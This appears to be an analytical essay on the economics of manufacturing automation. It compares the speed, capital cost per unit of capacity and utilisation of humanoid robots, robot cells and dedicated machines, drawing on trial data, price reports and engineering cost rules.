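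According to Punto Informatico's *Agility svela Digit 5*, Agility puts the accuracy of Digit 4, the model that GXO uses, at about 98%, so roughly one tote in 50 went wrong in some way. Digit 4 runs for two hours for every hour of charging, which limits it to 16 hours a day. Agility says the next model, Digit 5, will run for 90 minutes on a nine-minute charge, enough for more than 20 hours a day.

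### Output as a share of a worker's

In January 2026 the Shenzhen company UBTech said that its Walker S2 humanoid reaches 30 to 50% of a worker's productivity on some tasks, and that the company aims for 80% by 2027. Jacobs relays these figures from the Financial Times in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*, and lists the robot's jobs as moving parts between stations, stacking boxes and inspecting for defects. A person still has to change the robot's hands between tasks.

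A robot that works at half a worker's speed needs 16 hours to match an eight-hour shift. At 30% it would need almost 27 hours, so it could not match one worker's daily output even by running day and night. At 80% it would need ten hours. The Daiwa analyst Kelvin Lau argues that 80% could be enough for factories, because robots need no breaks or holidays. UBTech's figures are self-reported, but a company selling robots has little reason to understate what they can do.

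Aitu, a Chinese maker of sewing equipment, gave an even lower figure in June 2026. Its chief executive told 潮新闻 that the company's garment robot works at 20 to 30% of a person's efficiency and can only do simple loading and unloading. At a trade fair, the reporter watched the robot take ten seconds to bring a piece of cloth to the table. The robot rolls on wheels and needs different hands for different operations.

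Failed attempts and substandard sewing reduce Aitu's output a little further. According to Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), the company reports a 97% success rate in separating pieces of fabric, for one product and one type of cloth. More than 98% of the resulting sewing meets its quality standard. Multiplying the two rates suggests that about 95% of attempts produce a good seam.

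Xinhua also reports on the G2, a robot from PIABOT Robotics that cut screw threads inside holes in aluminium seat-belt parts. It took as little as 12.9 seconds per cycle, compared with about 18 seconds for a worker. If the robot kept up its best time, it would finish about 40% more parts per hour, but Xinhua gives no average.

PIABOT says that in another trial, at an electronics manufacturer, the G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, an average of one every 12.6 seconds. If the tasks are independent, an error-free run of n tasks implies with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 3/n, which here is 0.13%. That is good for a humanoid, but it still allows an average of up to three errors in an eight-hour shift.

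Manufacturers' figures for humanoids probably come from days when the robots worked better than usual. A 潮新闻 reporter found that the humanoids from Zeekr's car factory had gone back to the laboratory for adjustment. Over the previous year, manufacturers had also refused all of the reporter's requests to see humanoids at work, most often with the excuse that the robots were back in the laboratory.

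### A robot cell and a worker on the same motor line

Kim and colleagues give a much fuller comparison with people. They all work for Neuromeka, the Korean company whose factory hosted the trial, but they report their method and timings in detail. Their two-armed cell took over the last manual station on a motor line. The motors arrive in random positions, the cables bend, and each cable has only 0.3 to 0.6 millimetres of clearance in its hole.

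The cell uses pre-programmed motions for the predictable steps and neural networks for gripping the motor, inserting the cables and soldering. Kim and colleagues trained the networks on less than 20 minutes of data per task. One arm handles the motor and cables while the other holds the soldering iron. When a sensor under the motor detects a stuck cable, the first arm pulls the cable back a few millimetres and tries again.

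Kim and colleagues timed 37 cycles by three experienced workers, who averaged 141 seconds per motor. The robot averaged 159 seconds, about 13% longer. Its times varied less because the workers occasionally needed more than three minutes to correct a mistake.

The researchers then projected output over an eight-hour shift. To comply with Korean law, the workers alternate 50 minutes of work with ten minutes of rest, and the robot takes no breaks. In their projection, the robot overtakes the worker after about an hour. The averages show why:

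- worker: 3,000 seconds of work per hour / 141 = 21.3 motors an hour
- robot: 3,600 seconds per hour / 159 = 22.6 motors an hour

Based on these averages, the robot catches up with the worker during the worker's first break. The worker moves ahead again in the second hour, but the robot takes the lead during the second break and keeps it. After eight hours the robot has made 181 motors, about 6% more than the worker's 170.

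But this projection assumes that nobody interrupts the robot. In the trial, including pauses for loading and unloading, it made a motor every 172 seconds. At that rate it would make 167 in eight hours, slightly fewer than the worker's 170. The worker's total is also extrapolated, from 37 cycles, so a difference this small means little. The trial is evidence that the robot can roughly match a worker's output over a shift, but it doesn't establish that the robot produces more.

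The cell may help the factory more by freeing the operator. One person used to run a machine that dips circuit boards (73 seconds per motor), solder the cables (163 seconds, including moving between tasks) and check the finished motors (84 seconds), which took 319 seconds in all. With the robot soldering, all three jobs can happen at once. Kim and colleagues estimate that this stage would then take 160 to 176 seconds per motor, which would raise its throughput by 81 to 99%. But making a whole motor takes about 3,200 seconds, and they estimate a gain of only about 5% across the entire process.

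The operator still has to load and unload the cell every 12 to 15 minutes. In the trial, the operator also spent about 47 seconds repairing each of the two cables that the robot had failed to seat properly.

### Motion planned for the robot's own body

Humanoids are slow partly because of how people teach them to move. People often record a person doing a job and convert the recording into joint movements for the robot. *Beyond Human-Derived Motion* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with motion planned for the robot's own body.

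The researchers had a Unitree H1-2, an adult-sized humanoid, pick up a block and stack it as a simple stand-in for handling building materials. For the first condition, one person with construction experience demonstrated the job in front of a phone camera and depth sensor, and software transferred the arm movements to the robot. For the second, the researchers calculated the joint angles that would reach the same four targets and connected them with smooth movements. The robot held a half-squat throughout, which kept all the targets within easy reach. It performed each version three times and reached every target each time.

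| Measure | Motion copied from a person | Motion planned for the robot | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 25.03 s | 12.87 s | 1.9 |
| Distance the block travelled | 4.33 m | 0.92 m | 4.7 |
| Mechanical work by both arms | 247.3 J | 58.7 J | 4.2 |

The planned motion took less time because its path was shorter. Chang and colleagues limited it to half the robot's maximum joint speed, and the block moved more slowly on average, at about 7 centimetres a second compared with 17 for the copied motion. The copied motion lifted the block high above the work area and returned to the pick-up point eight times per trial, compared with three for the planned motion. The robot had copied some of the person's movements that did not help it reach any target.

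If a humanoid at 40% of a worker's output could cut the time for its whole job by the same proportion, it would reach about 78%, just short of UBTech's 80% target, with no change to its motors. But there is no evidence that factory humanoids waste this much movement. The experiment had one demonstrator, one short sequence and three trials per condition, and the robot did not walk. The researchers designed the faster motion by hand for this sequence, so a factory would need to generate such motions automatically to benefit across many tasks. The energy figures omit the legs, which had to hold the squat.

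### Ratios on the same task

Humanoids have produced from a fifth of a person's output to roughly the same amount, except in tapping, where the G2 was faster than a person. Dedicated machines are typically around ten to thirty times as fast as robots designed for speed. They can be hundreds of times as fast when they form a whole shape at once, and nearly a hundred times as fast when compared with a humanoid.

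Aime's parcel output was 1.02 times that of Figure's robots. A sorting machine that handles 10,000 to 20,000 parcels an hour is 8 to 16 times as fast as Figure's station, but it does a different part of the job. The sorter sends each parcel to the right chute, while the humanoids do the earlier step of placing parcels on the sorter with their labels readable. Twelve such stations could feed a sorter running at 15,000 parcels an hour. A more direct alternative to the humanoid is a set of cameras that can read a label from several sides, so that nobody has to turn the parcel over.

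A machine that places electronic components is typically rated at 100,000 an hour. That is 16 times as fast as ABB's small six-axis arm on its test cycle and about eight times as fast as the delta robot that handled sweets. The real gap is wider, because neither robot's cycle includes the time needed to align a tiny part with its place on the board. The machine would be 80 times as fast as a humanoid that placed components as quickly as Figure 03 turns parcels.

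Driving screws gives a smaller ratio, because the screw takes time to turn. A screw that needs ten turns takes one second at 600 turns a minute, whether a robot arm or a fixed machine holds the screwdriver. An arm that needs another second to move to the next hole would drive 1,800 screws an hour. A fixed station that also needs a second to bring in the next product would drive 14,400, eight times as many, because it has eight screwdrivers. Humanoids are not yet competitive at this job. Tan Dapeng, an engineering professor at Zhejiang University of Technology, told 潮新闻 that they still have difficulty lining up threads and coping with badly made nuts.

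The ratio is larger for screw capping, a similar task. By the manufacturers' ratings, AROL's rotary capper is 27 times as fast as Pack'R's programmable gantry, though part of the difference is because the gantry handles larger caps.

Glass bulbs are the extreme case. Nobody has published a rate for a humanoid blowing glass, but one that matched the speed of the best team of glassblowers would be 100 to 1,000 times slower than Corning's ribbon machine.

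## What a unit of capacity costs

A $100,000 robot cell that can make 1,000 units an hour costs $100 per unit of hourly capacity. Dividing that figure by the 8,760 hours in a year gives a k of about 1.1 cents if the cell never stops and makes no bad parts. Comparing two machines this way assumes that both run at full load, which favours the dedicated machine.

### Drexler's thousandfold calculation

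The largest estimate of the gap comes from *Toward deep automation* by Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology. Drexler compares two ways of making a product that needs 1,000 motions. For illustration, suppose that a robot costs $50,000 and makes one motion a second.

- **Robots in parallel.** Each of 1,000 robots builds whole products. One robot needs 1,000 seconds per product, so together they finish one product a second, or 3,600 an hour. They cost $50 million, or about $13,900 per unit of hourly capacity.
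- **A chain of simple devices.** Each of 1,000 devices makes a single motion and passes the product on. At a hundredth of a robot's price, a device costs $500 and the chain costs $500,000, as much as ten robots. At ten times a robot's speed, the chain finishes a product every tenth of a second, or 36,000 an hour. That is about $13.90 per unit of hourly capacity.

The chain costs a hundredth as much as the robots and makes ten times as many products, so its output per dollar is 1,000 times higher. This ratio is the price advantage of one device (100) times its speed advantage (10), so it doesn't depend on how many motions the product requires. Drexler assumes both numbers and cites no measurements for them.

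The chain's advantage shrinks quickly under less favourable assumptions. Suppose a device costs a tenth as much as a robot and works three times as fast, and the frame and feeders cost as much as all the devices together. The chain then costs $10 million and makes 10,800 products an hour. That is about $926 per unit of hourly capacity, 15 times better than the robots. This comparison somewhat understates the chain's advantage, because robots need fixtures and feeders too. If those also doubled the cost of the robots, the chain would be 30 times better.

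A device as simple as a small pneumatic cylinder with its valve and sensors can cost about $500, although a station that drives screws typically costs several thousand dollars. The robot's price matters just as much. Drexler's example of costly robot hardware is a hand priced at €110,000 in 2022, including installation, training and support. But if a whole humanoid costs $13,500, a device at a hundredth of its price would cost $135.

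Drexler expects AI to help design specialized devices and factories to mass-produce them once demand is large enough. In an addendum, he quotes a BBC report on a Chinese company whose chess-playing robot would have sold for around $40,000 because of its expensive arm. The company claims that engineering with AI brought the cost down to $1,000. But the product that became cheaper was a robot arm, so better design may lower the prices of both robots and dedicated machinery without changing their ratio.

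### Prices of arms and humanoids

Order data are the best evidence of what buyers pay for robot arms. According to American Machinist's *Robot Demand Surges as Manufacturing Expands* (2026), companies in the United States and Canada ordered 10,989 robots worth $723.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, an average of about $65,800 each. Of these, 1,831 were collaborative robots, or cobots, which limit their own force so that they can work near people. The cobots averaged about $34,800 and the other robots about $72,000. The average cobot price was similar in 2025, when The Robot Report recorded 7,212 orders worth $241 million, or about $33,400 each.

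Humanoid prices vary far more, and people often quote target prices as if they were actual prices. The table converts yuan at the June 2026 rate of about 6.8 to the dollar.

| Humanoid | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree R1 | from $4,000 | list price |
| Astribot T1 | from $13,300 | list price |
| Unitree G1 | from $13,500 to $16,000 | list price, in two reports |
| All Unitree humanoids, January to September 2025 | $24,700 | average selling price |
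| Leju Kuavo, 2025 | $45,400 | average selling price |
| Unitree H1 | $90,000 | approximate selling price |
| Agility Digit | $200,000 | purchase price in a company filing |
| Tesla Optimus | $20,000 | target |

ECNS's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026) gives prices for the R1, the T1 and the Kuavo. Binder puts the G1 at about $13,500 in August 2026, and La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica* puts it at $16,000 in November. The G1 is the size of a child, so it cannot substitute for Digit in a warehouse.

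Tesla has not set a selling price for Optimus. *Себестоимость Tesla Optimus планируют снизить до $20 000* (2026) reports that Elon Musk plans to lease the robots and expects the cost of making one to fall from about $30,000 to $20,000. He also claims that Optimus could be five times as productive as an average person. Tesla began production in October 2026 and expects to supply outside customers by the end of 2027, so nobody can yet check the cost or productivity figures.

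Unitree's accounts show that a robot's price can fall much faster than its production cost. The company's average selling price fell by 72%, from 593,000 yuan in 2023 to the 167,600 yuan that CnTechPost's *Unitree plans $610 million China IPO amid humanoid robot boom* (2026) reports for the first three quarters of 2025. ECNS reports that the average production cost fell by only 15% over the same period, from 73,200 to 62,200 yuan, or about $9,200. Most of the price cut therefore came out of Unitree's margin. For an industrial base that copies itself, production cost is more relevant than price because it reflects the materials, parts and work in each robot. Makers of dedicated machines also have margins, but they rarely publish them.

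Robots sold for industrial work are still expensive. *The Humanoid Robot Delusion* (Dotan, 2026) reports that investors and executives put the cost of a humanoid at $100,000 or more. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot doing the work of a $30-an-hour employee around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. Digit costs $220,000 with delivery and set-up, and the current model can run for at most 16 hours a day. If it matched a worker's pace, it would take about 65 weeks to pay for itself, excluding its service contract. Agility, its maker, estimates a payback time of 1.1 years.

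### From a robot to a working cell

Turning an arm into a working cell often costs more than the arm itself. *Robotics and automation for the food and beverage industry*, a guide from the Canadian development bank BDC, estimates that a complete project costs two or three times the price of a cobot, or five or six times the price of an industrial robot. Zane Michael, a director at the robot maker Yaskawa Motoman, gives a rule of four to six times in Inbolt's *What are Integration Costs?*.

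Lanpdt's *Industrial Robot Integration* breaks the cost down further:

| Part of the cell | Share of total cost | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|
| Arm and controller | 25–35% | $35,000–90,000 |
| Gripper or other tool | 10–20% | $8,000–45,000 |
| Fixtures and feeders | 10–20% | $10,000–50,000 |
| Fencing, scanners and emergency stops | 8–15% | $7,000–35,000 |
| Controls and their integration | 10–15% | $12,000–40,000 |

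Installation and commissioning cost extra. If the arm makes up 25 to 35% of the total, the total is about three to four times the arm's price, a lower multiple than BDC's and Michael's. These multiples are companies' rules of thumb and depend heavily on the task. But even at a multiple of three, a cell built around the average industrial arm costs $216,000, and at six it costs $432,000. The capping example at the start assumed that installation only doubled the robot's price, so it used a low estimate of the robot's installed cost.

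Dedicated machines usually come with their own tools and guards, so installation adds a smaller share to the price. They still need conveyors and sometimes extra equipment upstream. A conventional palletizer (a machine that stacks cases on pallets) serving several product lines needs a complex conveyor system to collect a full layer or load of one product before stacking it. A robot can avoid that system by building several pallets at once, which suits lines running below about 15 cases a minute each (AgriTechTomorrow, 2018).

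Floor space also costs money. At an assumed $2,000 per square metre of factory, a fenced cell of 25 square metres takes up $50,000 worth of building. A dedicated machine often saves space because it replaces many cells. Musk said that Tesla's body shop became roughly three times smaller when the company began casting large body sections, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Cybertruck, Future Models To Get More Production Improvements* (2022).

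Humanoids need less new equipment around them, which is one of their main attractions. Infobae's *Robots humanoides* (2026) puts a charging station at $500 to $3,000, changes to the workspace at $2,000 to $20,000 and network upgrades at $1,000 to $10,000. The midpoints add up to about $18,000, which is much less than the price of a Digit but nearly as much as the target price for Optimus. Electricity costs only $30 to $90 a year for one eight-hour shift a day.

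A humanoid's price normally includes its battery and onboard computer, but the robot cannot work while it charges, and covering that downtime adds more to the capital cost than the charger does. Keeping one position staffed all day takes 1.5 Digit 4 robots, or $330,000 at $220,000 each. With Digit 5's promised nine-minute charge, the same position would need 1.1 robots, or $242,000 if the price stayed the same. Any AI model too large for the onboard computer would add the cost of a share of a server.

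According to Khaberni's *أول موظف لا يطلب راتبا ولا إجازة.. حلم الشركات يتحول إلى واقع*, the filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that gives Digit's price also lists $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. This is a running cost, so it does not count towards k, but over five years it nearly equals the purchase price.

### Four tasks at two prices

A case erector opens flat cardboard, folds it into a box and seals it. BDC gives a price of $45,000 to $90,000 for a traditional machine and $120,000 to $200,000 for one built around a collaborative robot. At the midpoints of these ranges, the dedicated machine costs 42% as much as the robotic one. The prices are probably in Canadian dollars, but the currency does not affect the ratio.

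BDC says case erectors form 5 to 30 boxes a minute but does not give separate speeds for traditional machines and cobots. If both worked at the same speed, the cobot would need 2.4 times as much capital per box. If the traditional machine made 20 boxes a minute and the cobot 10, the traditional machine would cost $56 per box of hourly capacity and the cobot $267, a ratio of 4.7. If the traditional machine made 30 and the cobot 5, the ratio would be 14. The cobot takes up less room, however, and can handle box sizes that a traditional machine cannot.

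CobotCost's *Palletizing and case-packing*, an anonymous price guide, gives $60,000 to $160,000 for an installed cobot cell that stacks 5 to 12 cases a minute on pallets. At the midpoints of those ranges, a cell costs $110,000 and stacks 510 cases an hour, or about $216 for each case per hour of capacity. Conventional in-line palletizers reach 200 cases a minute, according to a manufacturer's white paper cited in Beverage Industry's *The happy, hybrid palletizer medium*.

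Matching 200 cases a minute would take 17 of the fastest cobot cells, which would cost $2.7 million at $160,000 each. A high-speed palletizer with its conveyors typically costs roughly $500,000 to $1.5 million, an estimate based on general knowledge of the industry rather than a quotation. At $1 million, the palletizer costs $83 per unit of hourly capacity, and the robots need 2.6 times as much capital per unit. The ratio runs from 1.7 to 5.2 across the price range. A large industrial arm that lifts several cases at once would narrow the gap.

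Some machines combine robots with dedicated equipment. Manufacturing Automation describes a palletizer in which robots turn and position the cases and conventional equipment deposits each finished layer. The robots don't lift the cases, so they exceed 40 cycles a minute, but the machine costs more than a conventional high-speed palletizer.

According to Yamaha's *MOUNTER*, the YSM20R is the fastest placement machine in its class. Resellers give its speed as 95,000 electronic components an hour, and Meraif, a dealer in Guangdong, offers it for $67,000. Doubling the price to allow for feeders and installation gives $1.41 per unit of hourly capacity.

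Michael says a small robot arm such as Yaskawa's MotoMini costs less than $20,000 without a gripper or safety equipment. At four times that price, a complete cell would cost up to $80,000. An $80,000 cell making 6,200 placements an hour, the rate of ABB's small arm on its test cycle, would cost $12.90 per placement of hourly capacity, nine times as much as the Yamaha machine.

The dealer's price may be too low. SparkFun, an American electronics company, says in *Our New Desktop Pick and Place Machine* that its production machine costs about $250,000. If the Yamaha machine cost that much and feeders and installation again doubled the total, the ratio would fall to 2.5. But if aligning each part with the board doubled the arm's time per component, both ratios would double.

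Car makers usually build the rear of a car body from many stamped pieces of sheet metal, which robots weld together. A very large die-casting press can instead form most of the rear underbody in one piece. S&P Global Mobility estimates that a 6,000-ton press makes one casting every 120 to 150 seconds, and 100,000 to 150,000 a year. Tesla's cast rear structure for the Model Y consists of two pieces of metal and needs 1,600 fewer welds than the Model 3's body.

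At an assumed three seconds per weld, those 1,600 welds would take one robot 80 minutes. Keeping up with the press would take about 36 robots, which would cost about $10 million at the average arm price plus four times that for integration. The conventional route also needs stamping presses and dies, while the casting route needs furnaces, trimming and inspection.

Musk said in 2022 that large castings had reduced the number of body-welding robots per unit of capacity by 70%. The capital saving is smaller because the casting equipment that replaces the robots also costs money. According to InsideEVs' *tesla giga casting manufacturing becomes mainstream*, Toyota expects the technology to halve plant investment, which implies a capital ratio of about two. That is a manufacturer's forecast, and S&P Global Mobility warns of distorted castings, long tool changes and extra inspection.

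### The six-tenths rule

A larger machine usually costs less per unit of capacity than a smaller one of the same type. Engineers who estimate the cost of chemical plants express this with a power law:

C₂ = C₁ × (Q₂ / Q₁)ⁿ

Under the six-tenths rule, cost C is proportional to Q^n, where Q is capacity and n is often about 0.6. When n is 0.6, ten times the capacity costs 10^0.6, or about four, times as much, so capital per unit of capacity falls by about 60%.

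A storage tank shows where such an exponent comes from. Doubling every dimension of the tank multiplies its volume by eight but its surface only by four. If the walls stay equally thick, the metal in them grows with the surface, and the cost rises with capacity to the power of two thirds. The saving is smaller for a tank under pressure, because a wider tank needs thicker walls. Other parts barely grow with capacity. A large tank may need the same level sensor and control panel as a small one.

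AIChE's *Scaling Laws In Process Engineering* recommends estimating an unknown exponent by dividing the equipment into its main components and working out how each component's cost grows with size. Near a given size, the exponent is the average of the components' exponents, weighted by their shares of the cost. If three quarters of a tank's cost grows with an exponent of two thirds and the rest is fixed, the exponent for the whole tank is 0.5.

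Engineers have measured these exponents mainly in process industries, where equipment holds, heats or moves fluids. Seoul National University's *Estimation of Capital Costs* gives values for whole plants from 0.45 for chlorine to 0.80 for vinyl acetate, with methanol, nitric acid and styrene at 0.60. For single pieces of equipment, Process Engineering's *COST/CAPACITY RELATIONSHIPS from first principles* gives 0.68 for blowers and fans, 0.73 for distillation columns with trays, and 0.5 to 0.7 for boilers. A tenfold increase in capacity cuts capital per unit of capacity by 72% with an exponent of 0.45, but by only 37% with an exponent of 0.80.

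A factory gets no such saving by buying more robots. Ten identical cells cost ten times as much as one, apart from any discount and shared programming, so n is close to 1. Robots get cheaper when their makers produce more of them, but that lowers the price of every cell, including the first.

Dedicated machines with many heads fall between a tank and a row of robots in how their cost rises with capacity. Suppose a rotary capper has a frame, drive and feeder costing $300,000, plus $20,000 per head. It costs $500,000 with 10 heads and $900,000 with 30, so three times the capacity costs 1.8 times as much, an exponent of 0.54. Going from 30 heads to 60 raises the cost to $1.5 million, an exponent of 0.74. The exponent rises because the shared parts make up less of the total cost as heads are added. In practice, the frame would also have to grow.

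Prices for placement machines suggest that larger machines can offer only a modest saving per unit of capacity. SparkFun paid $2,800 plus $640 shipping for its desktop model. Assuming it places 3,000 components an hour, as a machine of this class might, it costs $1.15 per unit of hourly capacity before installation. The Yamaha machine costs $0.71 on the same basis. It has about 32 times the capacity for 19 times the price, which means price rises with capacity to the power of 0.86. The desktop model is also less reliable, and SparkFun warns buyers to expect quirks and very little support.

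Machines can also be scaled up only to the largest size anyone can build. S&P Global Mobility puts Tesla's Shanghai casting capacity at up to 600,000 rear floors a year, which takes three or four presses. Each additional press costs roughly as much per unit of capacity as the first.

### Capital ratios and speed ratios

On the central estimates, robots need roughly 2 to 9 times as much capital per unit of capacity as dedicated machines in the four tasks. The dedicated machines are 2 to 36 times as fast.

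| Task | Dedicated machine, dollars per unit of hourly capacity | Robot, dollars per unit of hourly capacity | Speed ratio | Capital ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erecting boxes | 56 | 267 | 2, assumed | 4.7 |
| Stacking cases | 83 | 216 | 24 | 2.6 |
| Placing components | 1.41 | 12.90 | 15 | 9 |
| Car rear underbody | not published | not published | 36, estimated | 2, Toyota's forecast |

The capital ratio is the speed ratio divided by the ratio of installed costs. The palletizer is 24 times as fast as a cobot cell but costs nine times as much, so its capital ratio is 2.6. The case erector is twice as fast and costs less than half as much, so its capital ratio is larger than its speed ratio.

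Fast machines are expensive partly because the buyer pays for every head and because their makers sell few of each design. A manufacturer that builds 20 palletizers of one model has to spread the engineering cost over 20 machines, whereas a robot maker can spread it over thousands of arms. A dedicated machine that sold in the thousands would be cheaper, and the capital ratio would move closer to the speed ratio.

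*Beyond the humanoid hype* (Moulin, 2025) compares a mass-produced $1,000 dishwasher with a humanoid costing $50,000 to $250,000. Romain Moulin runs Exotec, which sells specialised warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. He calls the dishwasher faster, but a person at a sink can roughly keep pace with a domestic machine. Most of the difference in cost per unit of capacity therefore comes from the 50- to 250-fold difference in price. However, somebody still has to load the dishwasher, and a humanoid could do other work after the dishes.

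The ratios are also much larger for humanoids in factories. If a humanoid at Digit's price placed components as fast as Figure's robots sorted parcels, at 416 an hour for each robot owned, it would cost $529 per unit of hourly capacity, about 375 times as much as the Yamaha machine. At the $20,000 target price for Optimus plus $18,000 for set-up, the ratio would be 65. If better batteries also let 1.1 robots sustain Figure's full pace of 1,248 an hour, the ratio would fall to about 24. The humanoid would still need 2.6 times as much capital per unit of capacity as the small arm. No humanoid has been shown to place components at this rate, so these figures only indicate how much would have to improve.

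None of the comparisons between arms and dedicated machines comes near Drexler's factor of 1,000, and the case erector suggests why. If making a box takes ten motions, the traditional machine costs about $6,750 per motion, roughly a 24th of the price of the cobot system, whereas Drexler assumed a hundredth. At ten boxes a minute, the cobot makes a motion every 0.6 seconds, but each mechanism in the traditional machine moves only once per box, or every three seconds. It is idle for most of that time while the cardboard moves and other parts of the machine operate. Each mechanism therefore makes motions at one fifth of the cobot's rate, and multiplying 24 by one fifth gives the same ratio of 4.7. To come closer to 1,000, a designer would have to make the mechanisms cheaper and also bring boxes to them much faster.

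## Idle time, breakdowns and small volumes

Machines sit idle when they lack orders or parts or when a jam needs clearing, and a dedicated machine is often idle longer because it makes only one family of products. Let m be the robot's capital per unit of output divided by the dedicated machine's when both run at full load. In the four tasks above, m is roughly 2 to 9.

### The break-even load

A machine that runs half as many hours makes half as many units with the same equipment, so its k doubles. If u_D is the utilisation of the dedicated machine and u_R that of the robot, the dedicated machine needs less capital per unit as long as

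u_D > u_R / m

If the robot is busy for 80% of the year and m = 10, the dedicated machine has to run for more than 8% of the year, or about 700 hours, to produce more per unit of capital. With m = 1,000, the ratio that Drexler claims for chains of simple devices, seven hours a year would be enough, so idle time would hardly matter. With the palletizer's ratio of 2.6, the threshold is 31%, or about 2,700 hours, which is more than a single weekday shift provides.

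The same rule applies over a machine's life. A press that runs 80% of the time for two years, then stands idle for eight because the product has changed, averages 16% utilisation over the decade. It still beats a robot that stays 80% busy throughout if m = 10, but not if m = 4, the ratio in the capping example.

National statistics are a poor measure of u. The Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2026) puts US manufacturing at 75.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, below its average of 78.2% since 1972. But it defines capacity as what a plant can produce on a realistic work schedule, so a factory that runs one shift for 2,000 hours a year can count as fully used even though its machines are idle for 77% of the year.

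### Machines come in whole numbers

Low demand is a particular problem for dedicated machines because a factory cannot buy a fraction of one. Whitney (2004) notes in *Assembly System Design Issues* that investment comes in set increments for fixed automation, whatever capacity is needed, but can scale with demand for flexible automation.

A cold header that makes 300 screws a minute could make about 158 million a year. An industrial base that needs one million a year would use 0.6% of that capacity, or about 56 hours of running time, so the capital per screw would be about 158 times as high as at full load.

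Instead of a header, the base could use a robot arm. The arm cannot squeeze a head onto a piece of wire, but it can load a small lathe that cuts screws from bar. Suppose, for illustration, that such a cell costs $100,000 and makes a screw every 30 seconds, or 1.05 million a year, and that a header with its thread-rolling machine costs $200,000. At full load, the lathe cell needs 75 times as much capital per screw as the header. But to make one million screws a year, the base needs only one cell or one header, so the cell is cheaper. The header becomes the better choice above about 2.1 million screws a year, when it is still idle almost 99% of the time.

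The next table extends the example to 1,000 different small parts, each with its own dedicated machine of the same price and speed. The lathe cells can switch between parts, so the base needs only enough of them to make the total output of all the parts.

| Units of each part per year | Cost of general-purpose cells | Cost of dedicated machines | Load on each dedicated machine |
|---|---|---|---|
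| 100,000 | $9.5 million | $200 million | 0.06% |
| 1 million | $95 million | $200 million | 0.6% |
| 10 million | $950 million | $200 million | 6% |
| 100 million | $9.5 billion | $200 million | 63% |
| 1 billion | $95 billion | $1.4 billion | 91% |

At the smallest scale, a full set of dedicated machines costs 21 times as much as the cells that could do the same work. A base that size would spend most of its capital on dedicated machines that rarely ran, so it is better off with general-purpose ones. The same dedicated set can serve a base a thousand times larger. At a billion units of each part, a base needs seven machines per part and uses 91% of their capacity, so rounding up to a whole machine adds only about 10% to its capital per unit.

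A growing base would pass through this range fairly quickly. Starting from one million screws a year, about one doubling is enough for the header to need less capital, and a little over seven are enough to fill it. The base would switch to dedicated machines first for its most common parts, such as screws and bearings, and would keep making low-volume parts on general-purpose equipment for longer.

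The penalty in the table is too high for three reasons. A header can make a family of screws if somebody changes its dies. If each dedicated machine made ten of the 1,000 parts, the base would need 100 machines, costing $20 million, and they would become the cheaper choice at about 210,000 units of each part. A base could also buy smaller machines. If the six-tenths rule held for headers, one with a tenth of the capacity would cost a quarter as much. Most importantly, a young base that trades with the rest of the economy can buy its screws from a supplier whose headers are already busy, so the full penalty applies only to a base that has to make everything itself.

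Robots also have some indivisible costs. Whitney lists tools and the equipment that presents parts to the robot as a fixed cost of flexible automation. Helaly (1986), in *Automatic Assembly*, describes a SCARA arm at RCA Laboratories that assembled a small gearbox every 16.5 seconds on average. Five vibrating bowls and two trays fed parts to the arm, and the feeding equipment accounted for almost 70% of what RCA spent on purchased components for the system.

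### Stoppages on long lines

Even a line with plenty of orders loses time to jams. If every station has to stop when one does, the line's efficiency is

E = Tc / (Tc + F × Td)

- Tc is the cycle time.
- F is the average number of stops per cycle.
- Td is the average length of a stop.

Each cycle takes Tc seconds of work plus an average of F × Td seconds of stoppage. Consider a line of 1,000 stations that each jam once in 100,000 cycles. The line then stops once in every 100 cycles, so F = 0.01. With a cycle of 0.5 seconds and stops of 30 seconds, the average loss is 0.3 seconds per cycle:

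E = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.01 × 30) = 62.5%

The line makes 4,500 units an hour instead of 7,200. Each station is very reliable, but there are 1,000 of them.

Running the line faster raises output less than proportionally, because stoppages still take 0.3 seconds per unit. At a cycle of 0.25 seconds, efficiency falls to 45% and output rises by only 45%, to about 6,500 an hour. Even infinitely fast stations would make no more than 12,000 an hour.

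At the same jam rate and with the same 30-second stops, Drexler's chain of 1,000 devices, which has a 0.1-second cycle, would be 25% efficient. A jam in one of his 1,000 parallel robots would stop only that robot, and at one motion a second each robot would lose 0.03% of its time. Stoppages would therefore cut the chain's thousandfold advantage to about 250-fold. For the chain to reach 90% efficiency at the same speed, each device could jam no more than once in 2.7 million cycles.

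Much of this trouble comes from faulty parts. Boothroyd Dewhurst's *An automatic assembly analysis*, a tutorial for cost-estimating software, analyzes an eight-part plate assembly. In the software's default settings, two parts in every thousand cause a stop, and each stop lasts 30 seconds. The machine in the example feeds seven of the parts automatically, which gives F = 0.014. With a two-second cycle, the formula gives an efficiency of 82.6%, matching the tutorial's downtime of just over 17%. The software also deducts 15% for general plant losses, so a machine designed for 30 assemblies a minute makes about 21.

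In Helaly's model, bad parts reduce a single robot's efficiency less than a dedicated machine's because the robot takes longer over each product. The model assumes a fault rate of 1% and a 30-second restart. If a product has ten parts and every faulty one causes a stop, each product loses an average of three seconds. A dedicated machine with a three-second cycle would therefore run at 50% efficiency. A robot that took three seconds over each part would need 30 seconds for the product, so the same three-second loss would leave it at 91%.

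### Buffers, parallel lines and quick repairs

A buffer is a short queue of parts between two sections of a line. If the upstream section stops, the downstream section keeps running on the queued parts, and if the downstream section stops, the upstream section can keep running until the queue is full. Whitney therefore recommends keeping buffers half full and giving each one room for twice as many parts as the line makes during a simple repair. A 30-second stop lasts 60 cycles on the example line, so each buffer would need 120 places.

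If nine such buffers divided the 1,000 stations into ten sections, each section would have F = 0.001 and an efficiency of 94%. The whole line would be slightly less efficient, because some stops last long enough to empty or fill a buffer.

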